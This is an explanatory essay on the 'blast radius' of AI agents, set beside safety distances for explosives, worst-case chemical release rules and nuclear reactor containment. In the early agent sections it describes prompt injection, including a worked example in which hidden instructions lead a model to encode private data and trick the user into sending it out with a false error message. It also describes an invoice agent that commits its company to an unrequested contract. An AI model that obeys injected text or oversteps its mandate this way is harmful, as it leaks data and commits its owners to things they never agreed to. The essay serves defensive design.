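# Blast radius: limiting the worst an AI agent can do, and how other technologies limited theirs

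## What blast radius means and how the term reached AI agents

In computing, the blast radius of a system is the most harm it could do, through failure or misuse, with the actions and access it has. The phrase comes from explosives, where it means the distance from a charge within which the blast does damage. Cloud operators and security engineers adopted it, and people have used it for AI agents since at least 2023. An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out with the tools it is connected to.

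Suppose a company connects such an agent to its customer database and lets it read and delete records, so that it can answer questions and clear out duplicates. It's easy to confuse how likely the agent is to do something bad with how bad the result could be. A better model or more careful instructions will make harm less likely, but they won't limit how bad it could be. As long as the agent's login allows it to delete every record, the loss of every record is inside its blast radius, even if it has deleted nothing but duplicates for a year. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) also separates the likelihood of harm from its possible extent, which it calls the theoretical blast radius.

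### Why the average loss hides the worst case

People usually combine the two answers by multiplying them. If *p* is the chance that a task goes wrong and *L* is the loss when it does, the expected loss per task is *p* × *L*. Suppose that on each task, agent A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million and agent B has a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10,000.

- Agent A: 1/10,000 × $10,000,000 = $1,000
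- Agent B: 1/10 × $10,000 = $1,000

By this measure the agents are equally risky. But if each does 1,000 tasks and its failures are independent, agent B will fail about 100 times and cost its owner about $1 million, with a standard deviation of about $95,000. The owner can budget for that, much as a shop budgets for theft. Agent A has about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of completing every task without a failure and costing nothing. In the other 10 per cent or so of cases, the owner loses at least $10 million. A company with $3 million in the bank can therefore absorb the losses from agent B, but has roughly a one in ten chance of not surviving agent A.

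Testing, if anything, makes this worse. A buyer who tried both agents on 1,000 tasks would see B fail repeatedly and, nine times out of ten, would see no failures from A. But the buyer could find the potential 10-million-dollar loss by reading the list of what A's login allows, without waiting for a failure.

The probability is also less reliable for an agent than the arithmetic suggests. The figure of 1 in 10,000 describes ordinary tasks, but an attacker chooses tasks deliberately and can reuse any wording that works.

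Likelihood still matters, because nearly every useful system could cause some dreadful outcome, and a firm that looked only at worst cases would never give anyone a password. But blast radius is a separate quantity that average harm doesn't show, and an engineer can often reduce it without knowing the probability of failure.

### What the surrounding system permits

A language model on its own produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a program called a harness, which passes some of that text to tools. A tool is ordinary software that does a specific task, such as searching a database or sending an email, and returns the result to the model. So the harm an agent can do depends heavily on which tools it has and what inputs those tools accept.

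Each tool comes with permissions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as distinct from writing to it. An agent's permitted actions are all those the surrounding system will let it take, which can differ a good deal from what the system's owner wants.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, describes a company that gives an agent the job of processing invoices. The agent finds that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every component lets the payment through, even though nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a new contract. An employee would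 probably have recognised the new commitment and asked someone, and conventional software would have stopped because no rule covered the case. The contract still falls within the agent's blast radius, which depends only on what the agent is permitted to do.

One way to shrink the set of permitted actions is to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits the files, programs and networks it can reach. The idea is older than agents. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a hardware version in which the processor holds two numbers, a base and a bound, that define the range of memory the running program may use. The hardware checks every memory address the program tries to access and blocks any outside that range. Because the program cannot change the two numbers, the limit holds even if the program is buggy or malicious. As OpenAI points out, a harness alone does not guarantee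 this isolation. That has to come from the environment in which the agent runs and the controls around it.

Agents in particular call for such limits because of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads redirect what it does. The company's database agent might open a customer complaint that contains an order to delete the account history. The model receives the complaint and the company's instructions as the same kind of text, so it may follow the customer's order. Developers can tell the model to ignore such orders, which makes it less likely to obey them. But in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison asks how anyone could be confident that this will work every time, given the endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction. He lists reports of the attack against products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab, among many others.

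### Least privilege

The oldest general answer is the rule of least privilege, which gives a program or user only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles. Their main reason was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", which is very close to the modern idea of limiting blast radius. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know" and added that designers could use it to decide where to put the firewalls inside a system.

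The paper starts by admitting that nobody knows how to build a system without flaws. Several of its other principles deal with what happens once a flaw exists. One is to deny access by default and list the cases in which it is allowed. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block a legitimate request, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow an illegitimate request, perhaps without anyone noticing. Another principle is to require two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough.

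Saltzer and Schroeder also saw why it is hard to say what a user can reach. In their example, to find out whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X, one has to check whether his name is on the list for that file, whether he can change that list, whether he can change the list of people who may change it, and so on. Likewise, if an agent has no permission to delete records but can read a file that contains an administrator's password, deletion is still in its blast radius.

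Least privilege limits access to what the job needs, but some jobs need a great deal. An agent that purges expired records must be able to delete records, so it can comply with the rule and still have a blast radius that covers the whole database. Its owner then needs another kind of limit, such as a cap on deletions per hour or a backup that the agent's login cannot access.

### From explosives to agents

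Nobody seems to have recorded who first borrowed the phrase from bombs for use in computing. It was in use by March 2019, when a version of *Principles of Chaos Engineering* listed "Minimize Blast Radius" as one of its principles. Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running system to see whether the rest keeps working, and the principle requires engineers to limit the harm to customers. O'Reilly's chapter *Minimize Blast Radius* describes the aim as "causing only a few customers a small amount of pain".

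In these texts the blast is a deliberate experiment, but other cloud engineers used the term for unplanned failures. CRN's *5 Things We Learned From Amazon CTO Werner Vogels At Re:Invent*, a report on a talk by Amazon's chief technology officer, uses it to describe the benefit of breaking a large database system into smaller pieces. In December 2020 another Amazon executive, Peter DeSantis, applied the same thinking to backup batteries. The company's large power supplies needed a dedicated room, and a fault there could affect a lot of equipment at once, so Amazon designed a small unit for each rack of machines. Simon Sharwood, a journalist who covered DeSantis's talk, put "blast radius" in quotation marks and explained it as "the extent of an incident's impact", which suggests that he did not expect all his readers to know the term.

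Sharwood's account survives in *Blast Radius* (2021), a post on the blog DSHR in which David Rosenthal applies the term to break-ins as well as outages. He recalls that in 2013 Stanford University discovered that intruders had compromised its Active Directory server, which authenticates users across the network. The university concluded that it could trust nothing on the network. It built a complete replacement in secret, since the attackers were watching and could read email, and then moved everyone across on a single day with new passwords. Rosenthal argues that authentication systems have a huge blast radius and that attackers favour them for this reason. He also includes two accidental failures from 2020, when faults in Microsoft's and Google's login systems took down many other services. Whether the cause was an intruder or a technical fault, the damage spread because everything else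 relied on one component.

An early use of "blast radius" for language models connected to tools appears in *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection* (Willison, 20 December 2023), though there may well be earlier ones. Willison saw no guarantee that a fix for prompt injection was coming soon. He advised developers to assume that anyone who can get text into the system can trigger any action they have made available to the model, and to design the system so that a successful attack does limited damage.

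In his worked example, hidden instructions tell the model to find private sales projections and encode them as a string of meaningless-looking characters. The model then shows the user a false error message saying that they can recover lost data by pasting the string into a certain website. Because the user sends the data rather than the model, a list of the agent's own network connections would have missed this attack. A complete estimate of the blast radius therefore has to include what the agent's output could get a person to do.

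The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Term: blast-radius*, an entry in a list of computing terms, recommends replacing the phrase with "extent" or "affected components". One reason is that the phrase comes from warfare and may distress people who have served in the military or lived in war zones. The other is that many people in the industry don't know the term and translators may get it wrong. Both are fair points. The replacements fit the entry's definition, which is about how far a vulnerability affects a software project, but they work less well for agents. "Affected components" describes something that has already happened, while the question about an agent is usually what could happen, and the harm may fall on people outside the software. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept the older term in 2026.

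### OpenAI's three definitions

By August 2026 the term covered several things, and OpenAI's guide of that month separates three. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send things. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible once the company's security controls are in force. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can cause by itself, before it needs a new decision from a person or a separate check.

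The guide words the middle definition in two ways. It first refers to the harm "still possible", but a page later it describes the effective blast radius of agents that a company runs itself as the "plausible scope and severity of harm" that remains. "Plausible" brings in likelihood, because somebody has to judge which harms are too far-fetched to count, and a busy reviewer might exclude a 1 in 10,000 failure. The stricter wording, "possible", is more useful, at least as a starting point.

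OpenAI applies the three ideas to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose the company using it has 200,000 case files and the agent's login opens all of them. The reachable surface is then broad, because it includes every file and a route to the outside world through the drafted messages. If the company then requires a member of staff to approve each message before it goes out, the agent can no longer send messages on its own, so sending is no longer part of the maximum completed effect.

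Reading the files remains within the blast radius. The agent has already opened them by the time the member of staff sees a draft, and refusing to send the draft does not undo that. The approval step also does not cover other permitted ways the contents could leave. If the agent can search the web, for example, it could put a customer's details into a search query without producing a draft for anyone to approve. Even when there is a draft, a reviewer in a hurry may approve a reply that contains another customer's address, so this disclosure remains within the effective blast radius although the agent cannot complete it alone.

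OpenAI therefore advises limiting an agent's access to data as well as its outward effects. The hypothetical company could give the agent a login that opens only the file for the case it is working on. The agent could still misread or leak that file, but it could not open the other 199,999.

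## Explosives and toxic chemicals: limits on quantity and distance

A login that opens one case file instead of 200,000 limits how much damage an agent can do at once. People who store explosives and toxic chemicals have long limited how much they keep, and the explosives trade also requires a minimum distance between the store and houses, roads and railways. These limits reduce the harm an explosion can do, but don't make one less likely. The people who set them assume that the store could blow up on any day and ask who would be within reach.

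### The American Table of Distances and Lake Denmark

*The American Table of Distances* (Hopler, 2007) traces rules on where to keep explosives back to at least a British act of 1719. An 1864 explosion that killed people and destroyed property up to ten miles away led to Britain's Explosives Act of 1875. Massachusetts drew on the British work for its own table of weights and distances in 1904.

American manufacturers took up the problem in 1909. Most explosives then travelled by rail, and the buildings that stored them stood close to the tracks, where an explosion could hit a passenger train. A committee of manufacturers decided that foreign rules did not suit American conditions and studied past accidents instead. *The History of Intraline Distance in the United States* (Hamilton and Crull, 2010) puts the number of accidents at over 200. They covered almost fifty years, and the largest involved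 about a million pounds of explosives (Institute of Makers of Explosives, 2017). From this study came the American Table of Distances of December 1910, which lists how far each quantity of explosives has to be from inhabited buildings and railways. Distances from public highways followed in 1914. The Institute of Makers of Explosives, a trade body, publishes the table today.

The committee looked for the distance at which buildings suffered substantial structural damage, ignoring broken windows and fallen plaster. A family living just outside the listed distance could therefore expect broken windows.

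On 10 July 1926, lightning started a fire in a temporary ammunition building at the US Navy's depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey. The contents exploded about five minutes later, and two more buildings blew up over the next 25 minutes, according to Zehrt's *Development and Technical Bases of US Department of Defense Intermagazine Distances* (2026). Fires kept setting off smaller stores for three days, and the accident destroyed about 200 buildings. Zehrt puts the number of dead at 21, but two other sources put it at 19: MSIAC's *Lake Denmark, New Jersey, USA* (2023), a poster from NATO's munitions safety centre, and Motto's *Disaster at Lake Denmark* (2026), a local centenary account. More people would probably have died if the accident had not happened on a Saturday afternoon, after working hours.

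The depot held surplus ammunition from the First World War, and some buildings contained unusually large amounts. A Navy history in the Navy Department Library describes the depot as fully loaded, after a wartime expansion to what people even then considered the absolute limits of safety. MSIAC calls the magazines dangerously overloaded. *The 1926 Lake Denmark Explosion*, a journal article on the disaster, argues that the American Table had not adequately allowed for stores that exceeded their capacity. A listed distance protects people only against the weight listed beside it. If depot staff store twice that weight, houses at the listed distance are too close.

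Congress investigated, and in May 1928 it adopted New Jersey's 1925 explosives law as the standard for the Army and Navy. The law included the American Table and allowed at most 250,000 lb in one magazine. Magazines of that size had to be 800 feet apart, or 400 feet if a hill or an earth bank stood between them. Congress also created a permanent Army-Navy board to keep the stores properly dispersed. A 1930 U.S. Naval Institute article describes the new depots, such as the one at Hawthorne, Nevada, as fields of small cement "igloos" in equally spaced groups.

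In 1945 the board tested whether the spacing between igloos would stop an explosion from spreading. Its engineers set off 250,000 lb of munitions in an igloo in Idaho, with another igloo only 185 feet to the side. The second igloo suffered minor damage and the munitions inside did not explode. The following year they repeated the test with 500,000 lb, and again the explosion did not spread. The board wanted to store the ammunition coming home from the war without buying much more land, so it recommended shorter distances between igloos of this design and a new limit of 500,000 lb in each. The military, persuaded by the tests, adopted both recommendations in 1956, doubling the largest explosion it allowed.

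### The cube-root formula

The current military rule is the Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025). It calculates most distances with one formula:

D = K × W^(1/3)

D is the distance in feet and W is the weight of explosive in pounds. K depends on how much damage the rule-makers will accept at that distance. The formula uses the cube root because a blast spreads in three dimensions. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume, so eight times as much explosive produces roughly the same pressure at twice the distance.

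For houses and other inhabited buildings, K is 40 for weights up to 100,000 lb, before any allowance for flying fragments.

- 8,000 lb: 40 × 20 = 800 feet
- 1,000 lb: 40 × 10 = 400 feet

The American Table sets the same two distances for commercial explosives if a barricade, such as a hill or an earth bank, screens the building from the magazine, and doubles them if there is no barricade. The two sets of rules differ more for very large stores. For 300,000 lb, the American Table requires 2,275 feet, and the military rule, which uses a K of 50 at that weight, requires 3,347 feet.

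The military rule uses smaller values of K where more damage is acceptable. The table below gives the resulting distances for 8,000 lb of explosives. The last row shows how far minor damage can extend and is not a required distance.

| K | Distance | Blast pressure (pounds per square inch) | What is at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 feet | 27 | Another magazine, behind a barricade |
| 9 | 180 feet | 12 | Another building on the same production line, behind a barricade |
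| 24 | 480 feet | 2.3 | A public road |
| 40 | 800 feet | 1.2 | An inhabited building |
| 328 | 6,560 feet | 0.07 | A large window, with a chance of breaking of just under 1 per cent |

A pressure of 1.2 pounds per square inch is more than eight times what a 90-mile-an-hour wind exerts on a wall. At K = 40, the Department of Defense expects the blast to break 85 per cent of the small windows facing it and practically all larger ones. It warns that ordinary buildings may not give complete protection. Whoever set the 800-foot circle therefore accepted a certain level of damage, and some harm will reach people outside it.

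Fragments need a separate rule, because a piece of a steel shell casing can kill someone well beyond the point where the blast is weak. For 451 to 30,000 lb of explosives, the military requires at least 1,250 feet between the explosives and inhabited buildings unless tests or analysis justify less. This is a default for the distance at which dangerous fragments thin out to one per 600 square feet of ground, though some can fly further. Commercial explosives have no heavy casing, so the American Table has no such minimum, but the Institute of Makers of Explosives states that nobody should use its table for bombs or shells.

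### Splitting one store into eight

Suppose a quarry company has 8,000 lb of explosives in one magazine behind an earth bank, and moves it into eight magazines of 1,000 lb, far away from one another. Each now needs 400 feet instead of 800. But the area of a circle depends on the square of its radius:

- One store: π × 800² = about 2.0 million square feet, or 46 acres
- Eight stores: 8 × π × 400² = about 4.0 million square feet, or 92 acres

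The worst single explosion now covers 11.5 acres, a quarter of what it did before, but twice as much land is within reach of an explosion somewhere. In general, splitting a store into *n* equal parts divides each distance by the cube root of *n* and multiplies the total area by the same factor.

Splitting one large magazine into eight small ones reduces the worst case, provided that only one explodes at a time, but the effect on average harm depends on why magazines explode. If each small magazine is as likely to explode as the large one was, perhaps because lightning strikes them equally often, there will be eight times as many explosions, each covering a quarter of the area, and the average area hit per year will double. If most accidents happen while someone is handling the explosives, and the company handles the same amount as before, the number of explosions may stay the same, and the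 average will fall to a quarter. Cloud operators later divided their computer systems for a similar reason, so that one fault affects few customers.

The total area doubles only if the circles don't overlap. The American Table allows 1,000-lb magazines to stand 36 feet apart with barricades between them. Eight in a row would stretch about 250 feet, and together their circles would cover roughly 16 acres, about a third of the land the single large store needed. The people just outside would then live near eight possible explosions, each much smaller than the one possible before.

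Dividing a hazard shortens its reach only if the reach depends on the quantity, so splitting the stock achieves much less for artillery shells. The military's default distance is 1,250 feet for both 1,000 lb and 8,000 lb of shells. Splitting 8,000 lb equally among eight widely separated stores would put eight times as much land within the required distance, and houses still couldn't be any closer to a store.

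### Why stores too close together count as one

If the quarry company builds its eight magazines 35 feet apart instead of 36, they count as one magazine holding 8,000 lb under the American Table. The required distance to the nearest house goes back up to 800 feet, and the company must measure it from each magazine as if that one held the whole stock. The ATF enforces the table and the same spacing requirement as part of the federal regulations for commercial explosives.

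One explosion can set off the next. A blast can drive in the door of a neighbouring magazine and throw debris onto the explosives inside. If the second explosion follows soon enough, the two blast waves merge into one as strong as if all the explosives had been in one pile. For equal stacks of W pounds, seen from the side, the Department of Defense gives the maximum interval as 4 × W^(1/3) milliseconds, which is 40 milliseconds for 1,000 lb.

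If a barrier's design, or a test like the one in Idaho, shows that it will stop an explosion from spreading between stacks, the military can use the stack that needs the greatest distance as its worst case. Otherwise it has to add all the stacks together. This default is cautious because the owner of the explosives has to show that the stacks are separate. Under the same rule, eight customer databases that share one administrator's password would count as one, however many machines they run on.

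### Holding less

Unlike a quarry, which needs explosives to blast rock, a chemical plant often stores a dangerous substance only for convenience. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, addressed this in *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* (1978). He wrote it after the Flixborough disaster of 1974, in which a cloud of leaking cyclohexane exploded at an English chemical plant and killed 28 people. Kletz wanted designers to ask whether they could hold less of the substance, replace it with a safer one or use it at a lower temperature and pressure before they took the usual approach of accepting a large stock and adding equipment to control it. Engineers call Kletz's approach inherently safer design. Holding less of a substance limits how much can leak, even if the plant is badly run.

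On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. The reaction heated the tank, and most of the contents escaped as a gas that drifted over the city and killed thousands of people.

The plant had protective equipment: a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But the company had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, workers had disconnected the flare for repairs, and the scrubber did not stop the release. Each device depended on people to maintain it and keep it ready. Union Carbide blamed sabotage for the water in the tank, while others blamed careless washing of pipes. Either way, the harm could be so great because the tank held 40 tonnes.

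Kletz pointed out that methyl isocyanate was an intermediate, which the plant made from other chemicals and then turned into pesticide. Storing it was convenient but not essential. The plant could have made it as needed and used it at once, so that only the amount in the pipes and reactors could escape. A different process could make the same pesticide without methyl isocyanate, but it still required phosgene, another poisonous gas. Replacing a substance may only exchange one hazard for another, whereas holding less of it directly reduces how much can escape.

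### EPA's worst-case release

In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate accidental chemical releases. The resulting 1996 rule, the Risk Management Program, covers plants that have more than a threshold amount of certain toxic or flammable substances. One part, 40 CFR 68.25, requires the owner to estimate how far a toxic gas could travel in the worst case, but not how likely that case is.

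The calculation starts with the largest amount in any single vessel or pipe. EPA explains that a smaller vessel may be the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or closer to the edge of the site. For substances that are normally gases, the owner assumes that the whole amount escapes within ten minutes. The owner must also assume a light wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so that the gas travels a long way before it thins out. An owner can assume better weather only if local records show that conditions were never this bad in the previous three years.

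Many waterworks disinfect water with chlorine from steel containers that hold 2,000 lb each. EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* gives a simple method for such a container.

- Release rate: 2,000 lb ÷ 10 minutes = 200 lb per minute
- Distance, from EPA's chlorine table: about 3 miles in open country or 1.3 miles in a town

The distance extends to the point where the chlorine concentration falls to about 3 parts per million, a level that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting injury. It is shorter in a town because buildings stir up the air and dilute the gas.

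If the container is inside a closed building, the guidance lets the owner multiply the release rate by 0.55, which reduces it to 110 lb per minute. The building is a passive safeguard, meaning it works without power, detection or human action. The containment building around a nuclear reactor has a similar purpose. An active safeguard, such as a scrubber that starts when a sensor detects chlorine, doesn't count in the worst-case calculation, even if it has worked in every test. At Bhopal, the equipment that could have stopped the gas was active. EPA also requires that a passive safeguard be able to survive the accident, so an owner can't count a wall that the bursting tank would knock down. Active safeguards may count in a separate calculation of a more likely accident.

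EPA applies similar reasoning to gases that a plant keeps liquid by refrigeration. If a wall around the tank would hold the spill in a pool more than a centimetre deep, the owner can treat the release as liquid evaporating from the pool. Otherwise, the owner has to assume that the whole spill becomes gas in ten minutes.

Administrative controls, meaning written procedures that limit how much staff put in a vessel, are an exception. SCDHEC's *Accidental Releases Analyzing Worst Case Scenarios*, a summary by South Carolina's regulator, lists these and passive safeguards as the only ones that count. If a plant's procedures forbid filling a 20-tonne tank more than halfway, its worst case is 10 tonnes. This seems inconsistent with the treatment of scrubbers. A 10-tonne tank would be a much better guarantee than a fill limit, which staff may not follow when a depot is under pressure to find room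 for surplus stock, as Lake Denmark showed.

The single-vessel assumption is also weaker than the explosives rule. Under EPA's reading, two tanks joined by a pipe with a closed valve count separately. This is reasonable for many leaks, since a hole in one tank does not usually make a hole in the next. At Bhopal, the gas came from only one of the plant's three tanks. But a fire or an earthquake could break several containers at once, and a waterworks with fifty chlorine containers in one shed reports the same worst case as one with a single container. Primatech, a safety consultancy, reports that EPA has asked for comments on whether groups of small vessels should count together and cited many incidents involving them.

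### When a smaller stock means more deliveries

A common objection to holding less of a chemical on site is that it can move the risk onto roads and railways. Suppose a waterworks switches from a 90-ton rail car of chlorine to one-ton containers. Its worst-case release rate falls from 18,000 lb per minute to 200, but workers must now load, drive, connect and disconnect 90 containers to replace each rail car. Each connection could leak, and a lorry carrying chlorine through a town has no building around it to help contain a release.

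EPA's calculation would reflect the improvement at the waterworks but not the extra traffic, because the rule exempts chemicals in transport and in storage connected with transport. The boundary between a plant's stock and a delivery in progress is also uncertain. *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that the proposed revision would leave the scope of this exemption unresolved.

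The objection has less force for a chemical that the plant makes itself. The Bhopal plant made its own methyl isocyanate, so storing less would not have required extra deliveries of it. Where a chemical does come by road, the owner may be able to avoid the deliveries altogether. A waterworks, for example, can make its disinfectant on site from salt water and electricity. If the deliveries can't be avoided, someone has to compare the whole route with the old arrangement. The 90 containers might still be better, because each can release at most a ninetieth of what a rail car holds, but the total number of leaks could well go up.

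### Public access and the rule in 2026

A chemical plant's worst-case estimate is useful both to the people who live nearby and to anyone who wants to attack the plant. The 1996 rule made the plants' risk management plans public. After objections, Congress passed a law in 1999 limiting public access to the part about effects beyond the plant, as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026) recounts. People can still read the worst-case estimates in federal reading rooms and take notes, but they cannot take copies away.

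EPA strengthened the wider rule in 2024. Oil refineries and chemical manufacturers would have to study safer technologies, and some would have to adopt at least one practicable passive safeguard or an equally protective combination of other measures. Plants would also have to give information about chemical hazards to people nearby who ask for it. Most of these duties begin on 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq.

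On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to withdraw or weaken many of these requirements before any had taken effect. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts this as the fourth proposed change in ten years. Only new processes in the program's strictest category would need a study of safer technologies, because EPA considers the design stage the best time for one. Kletz also thought it much easier to make a plant inherently safer during design. But owners of existing plants can often reduce their stock of chemicals without rebuilding anything, and the proposal would no longer require them to consider doing so. EPA would also drop the duty to answer requests for hazard information and remove the map from its public database, citing security.

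In support of the proposal, EPA noted that reportable accidents had fallen from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the 2024 requirements existed. But the largest possible accident may still be as large as before. EPA accepted comments until 10 April 2026 and expected to publish a final rule late in the year. The 1996 worst-case method, which assumes a ten-minute release from a single vessel, was still in the regulations in February 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked its copy.

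## Nuclear reactors: containment and the worst accident considered

American nuclear regulators, like the explosives trade, began with distance. A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive. If they escape, the wind can carry them for many miles. In 1950 a committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the government agency that then controlled the country's reactors, published a formula for the distance within which nobody should live:

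R = 0.01 × √P

R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power (the heat it produces) in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat and turns roughly a third of it into electricity.

- 3,000 megawatts: 0.01 × √3,000,000 = 17.3 miles

A circle of that radius covers about 940 square miles, three times the land area of New York City. The radius grows with the square root of the reactor's power, so the area grows in direct proportion to the power. Eight small reactors placed far apart would therefore need the same total land as one reactor eight times as powerful as each of them. Splitting a store of explosives into eight, by contrast, doubles the land needed.

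The formula contains no probability. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), however, the committee noted in the same year that proof that the chance of disaster was one in a million would settle its worries about the AEC's reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. General Electric, which ran the reactors, had too little operating experience and computing power to calculate that chance.

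### Containment buildings

Few electricity companies could buy 940 square miles of land, and a remote reactor is far from its customers. McCullough, Mills and Teller compared the hazard to "both explosive and virulent poison production under the same roof" in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper for a 1955 conference in Geneva. They thought the explosion would probably do little damage outside the reactor's shield. The poison was the danger to the public, and a gas-tight building might hold it in.

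General Electric had already put an experimental submarine reactor inside a steel sphere 225 feet across at West Milton, New York, where the site was too small for the distance rule. Commercial plants later used spheres and domes of steel or concrete, known as containment buildings.

Containment greatly reduced the land that a reactor's owner had to control, but the area that people might have to leave in an emergency was as large as the old exclusion zone. For a reactor of 1,500 megawatts thermal, the 1950 formula gives an exclusion distance of 12.2 miles. A draft of the siting rule that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted in 1962 reduced this to 0.7 miles, but it also listed an evacuation distance of 13.3 miles and put the nearest city at least 17.7 miles away.

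To calculate these distances, an applicant assumes a release of fission products from the core, then applies the building's expected leak rate and the local weather, as the regulation reproduced by FindLaw still describes. The AEC's worked example assumed a leak of 0.1 per cent a day, so almost all of the airborne material would still be inside after a full day.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, explains that these analyses generally assumed a substantial meltdown of the core. They also assumed that the containment building stayed intact, so the calculated distance was valid only if it did.

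### The maximum credible accident

The AEC called the accident used in such calculations the maximum credible accident, meaning the one whose consequences no other credible accident would exceed. It may not be the worst possible accident, because "credible" excludes anything the reviewers consider too unlikely. Unlike EPA's worst case for chemical plants, it therefore depends on a judgement of probability made before the calculation starts.

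Engineers knew that worse accidents were conceivable. *Hazards Summary Report for the Battelle Research Reactor*, by Chastain, Redmond and colleagues, listed a "maximum credible accident" and a "maximum hypothetical accident" separately.

Judgements about reactor safety were also open to pressure. In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers had too little information to be confident that the reactor would not endanger the public. The commissioners voted three to one to allow construction, on condition that the company resolve the doubts before running the reactor. One commissioner explained that waiting might delay a very important programme. In October 1966 a loose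 piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, but there was no dangerous release of radioactive material.

### WASH-740

In 1957, when Congress was preparing an insurance scheme for nuclear plants and wanted to know how large the claims could be, the Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the "worst possible" accidents rather than the worst "credible" ones. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) calculated the effects of such accidents at a reactor of 500 megawatts thermal. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the imaginary reactor stood 30 miles upwind of a major city. The 1950 formula would have required a distance of only 7 miles.

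In WASH-740's worst case, the reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. According to Time, the study estimated that this could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Siting analyses of the maximum credible accident assumed that containment would hold, so the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* is wrong to use that term for this case.

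Congress passed the insurance law that August. Private insurers offered up to $60 million per reactor and the government added $500 million, a figure Walker and Wellock call rather arbitrary. The two sums together would have covered 8 per cent of the $7 billion, although Congress could vote for more.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would. Congress asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown by then, and the worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC also paid a contractor to estimate the probability from operating records. The contractor estimated at most one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year with 1,000 reactors running. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgement,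 put the probability between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency did not release the update until 1973, when a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue.

### When reactors outgrew their containment

In the mid-1960s American utilities began to order much bigger reactors. They had run plants of up to about 200 megawatts of electricity, and by the end of the decade the Atomic Energy Commission had issued construction permits for 28 plants of 800 to 1,100 megawatts. The manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion.

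Size matters because a reactor still produces heat after it shuts down. The fission products go on decaying, and no control can stop them. McCullough and colleagues gave a rule for this decay heat:

H = 0.07 × P × t^(−0.2)

H is the decay heat, P is the reactor's normal thermal power, and t is the number of seconds since shutdown.

| Normal thermal power | After one hour | After one day |
|---|---|---|
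| 600 megawatts | 8 megawatts | 4 megawatts |
| 3,000 megawatts | 41 megawatts | 22 megawatts |

Even a day after shutdown, the larger reactor produces enough heat to boil away nearly ten litres of water a second. If a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails, the fuel melts.

Experts were confident that an older reactor's containment building would hold even if molten fuel burned through the steel vessel around the core. In 1966, while reviewing two large plants, Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, the AEC's safety advisers realised that they could no longer count on this. The fuel might melt through the concrete floor, a possibility that engineers nicknamed the "China syndrome". It might also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or release gases that exploded. The containment buildings were as strong as before, but the reactors inside them were much larger. Similarly,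 a sandbox built for one AI model may later have to hold a more capable one.

Some of the advisers wanted stronger containment buildings. General Electric wanted to make the emergency cooling so reliable that a melted core would no longer be credible, and one of its executives dismissed the regulators' "almost mystical belief" in containment. The company also argued, correctly as it turned out, that the AEC concentrated on a few dramatic accidents and overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious one. Clifford Beck of the AEC replied that General Electric had missed the value of independent lines of defence that work in different ways. A concrete building can help even when every pump, including the backups, has failed for a reason nobody thought of.

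An AEC task force reported in October 1967 that a core melt could breach containment if the emergency cooling failed, and that the best protection was cooling reliable enough to prevent the melt. The AEC kept its containment requirement but relaxed it. The 1965 draft criteria had required the building to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin". Some later European and Russian reactors have a core catcher, a structure under the vessel that spreads out and cools molten fuel, so a physical barrier against the China syndrome was possible.

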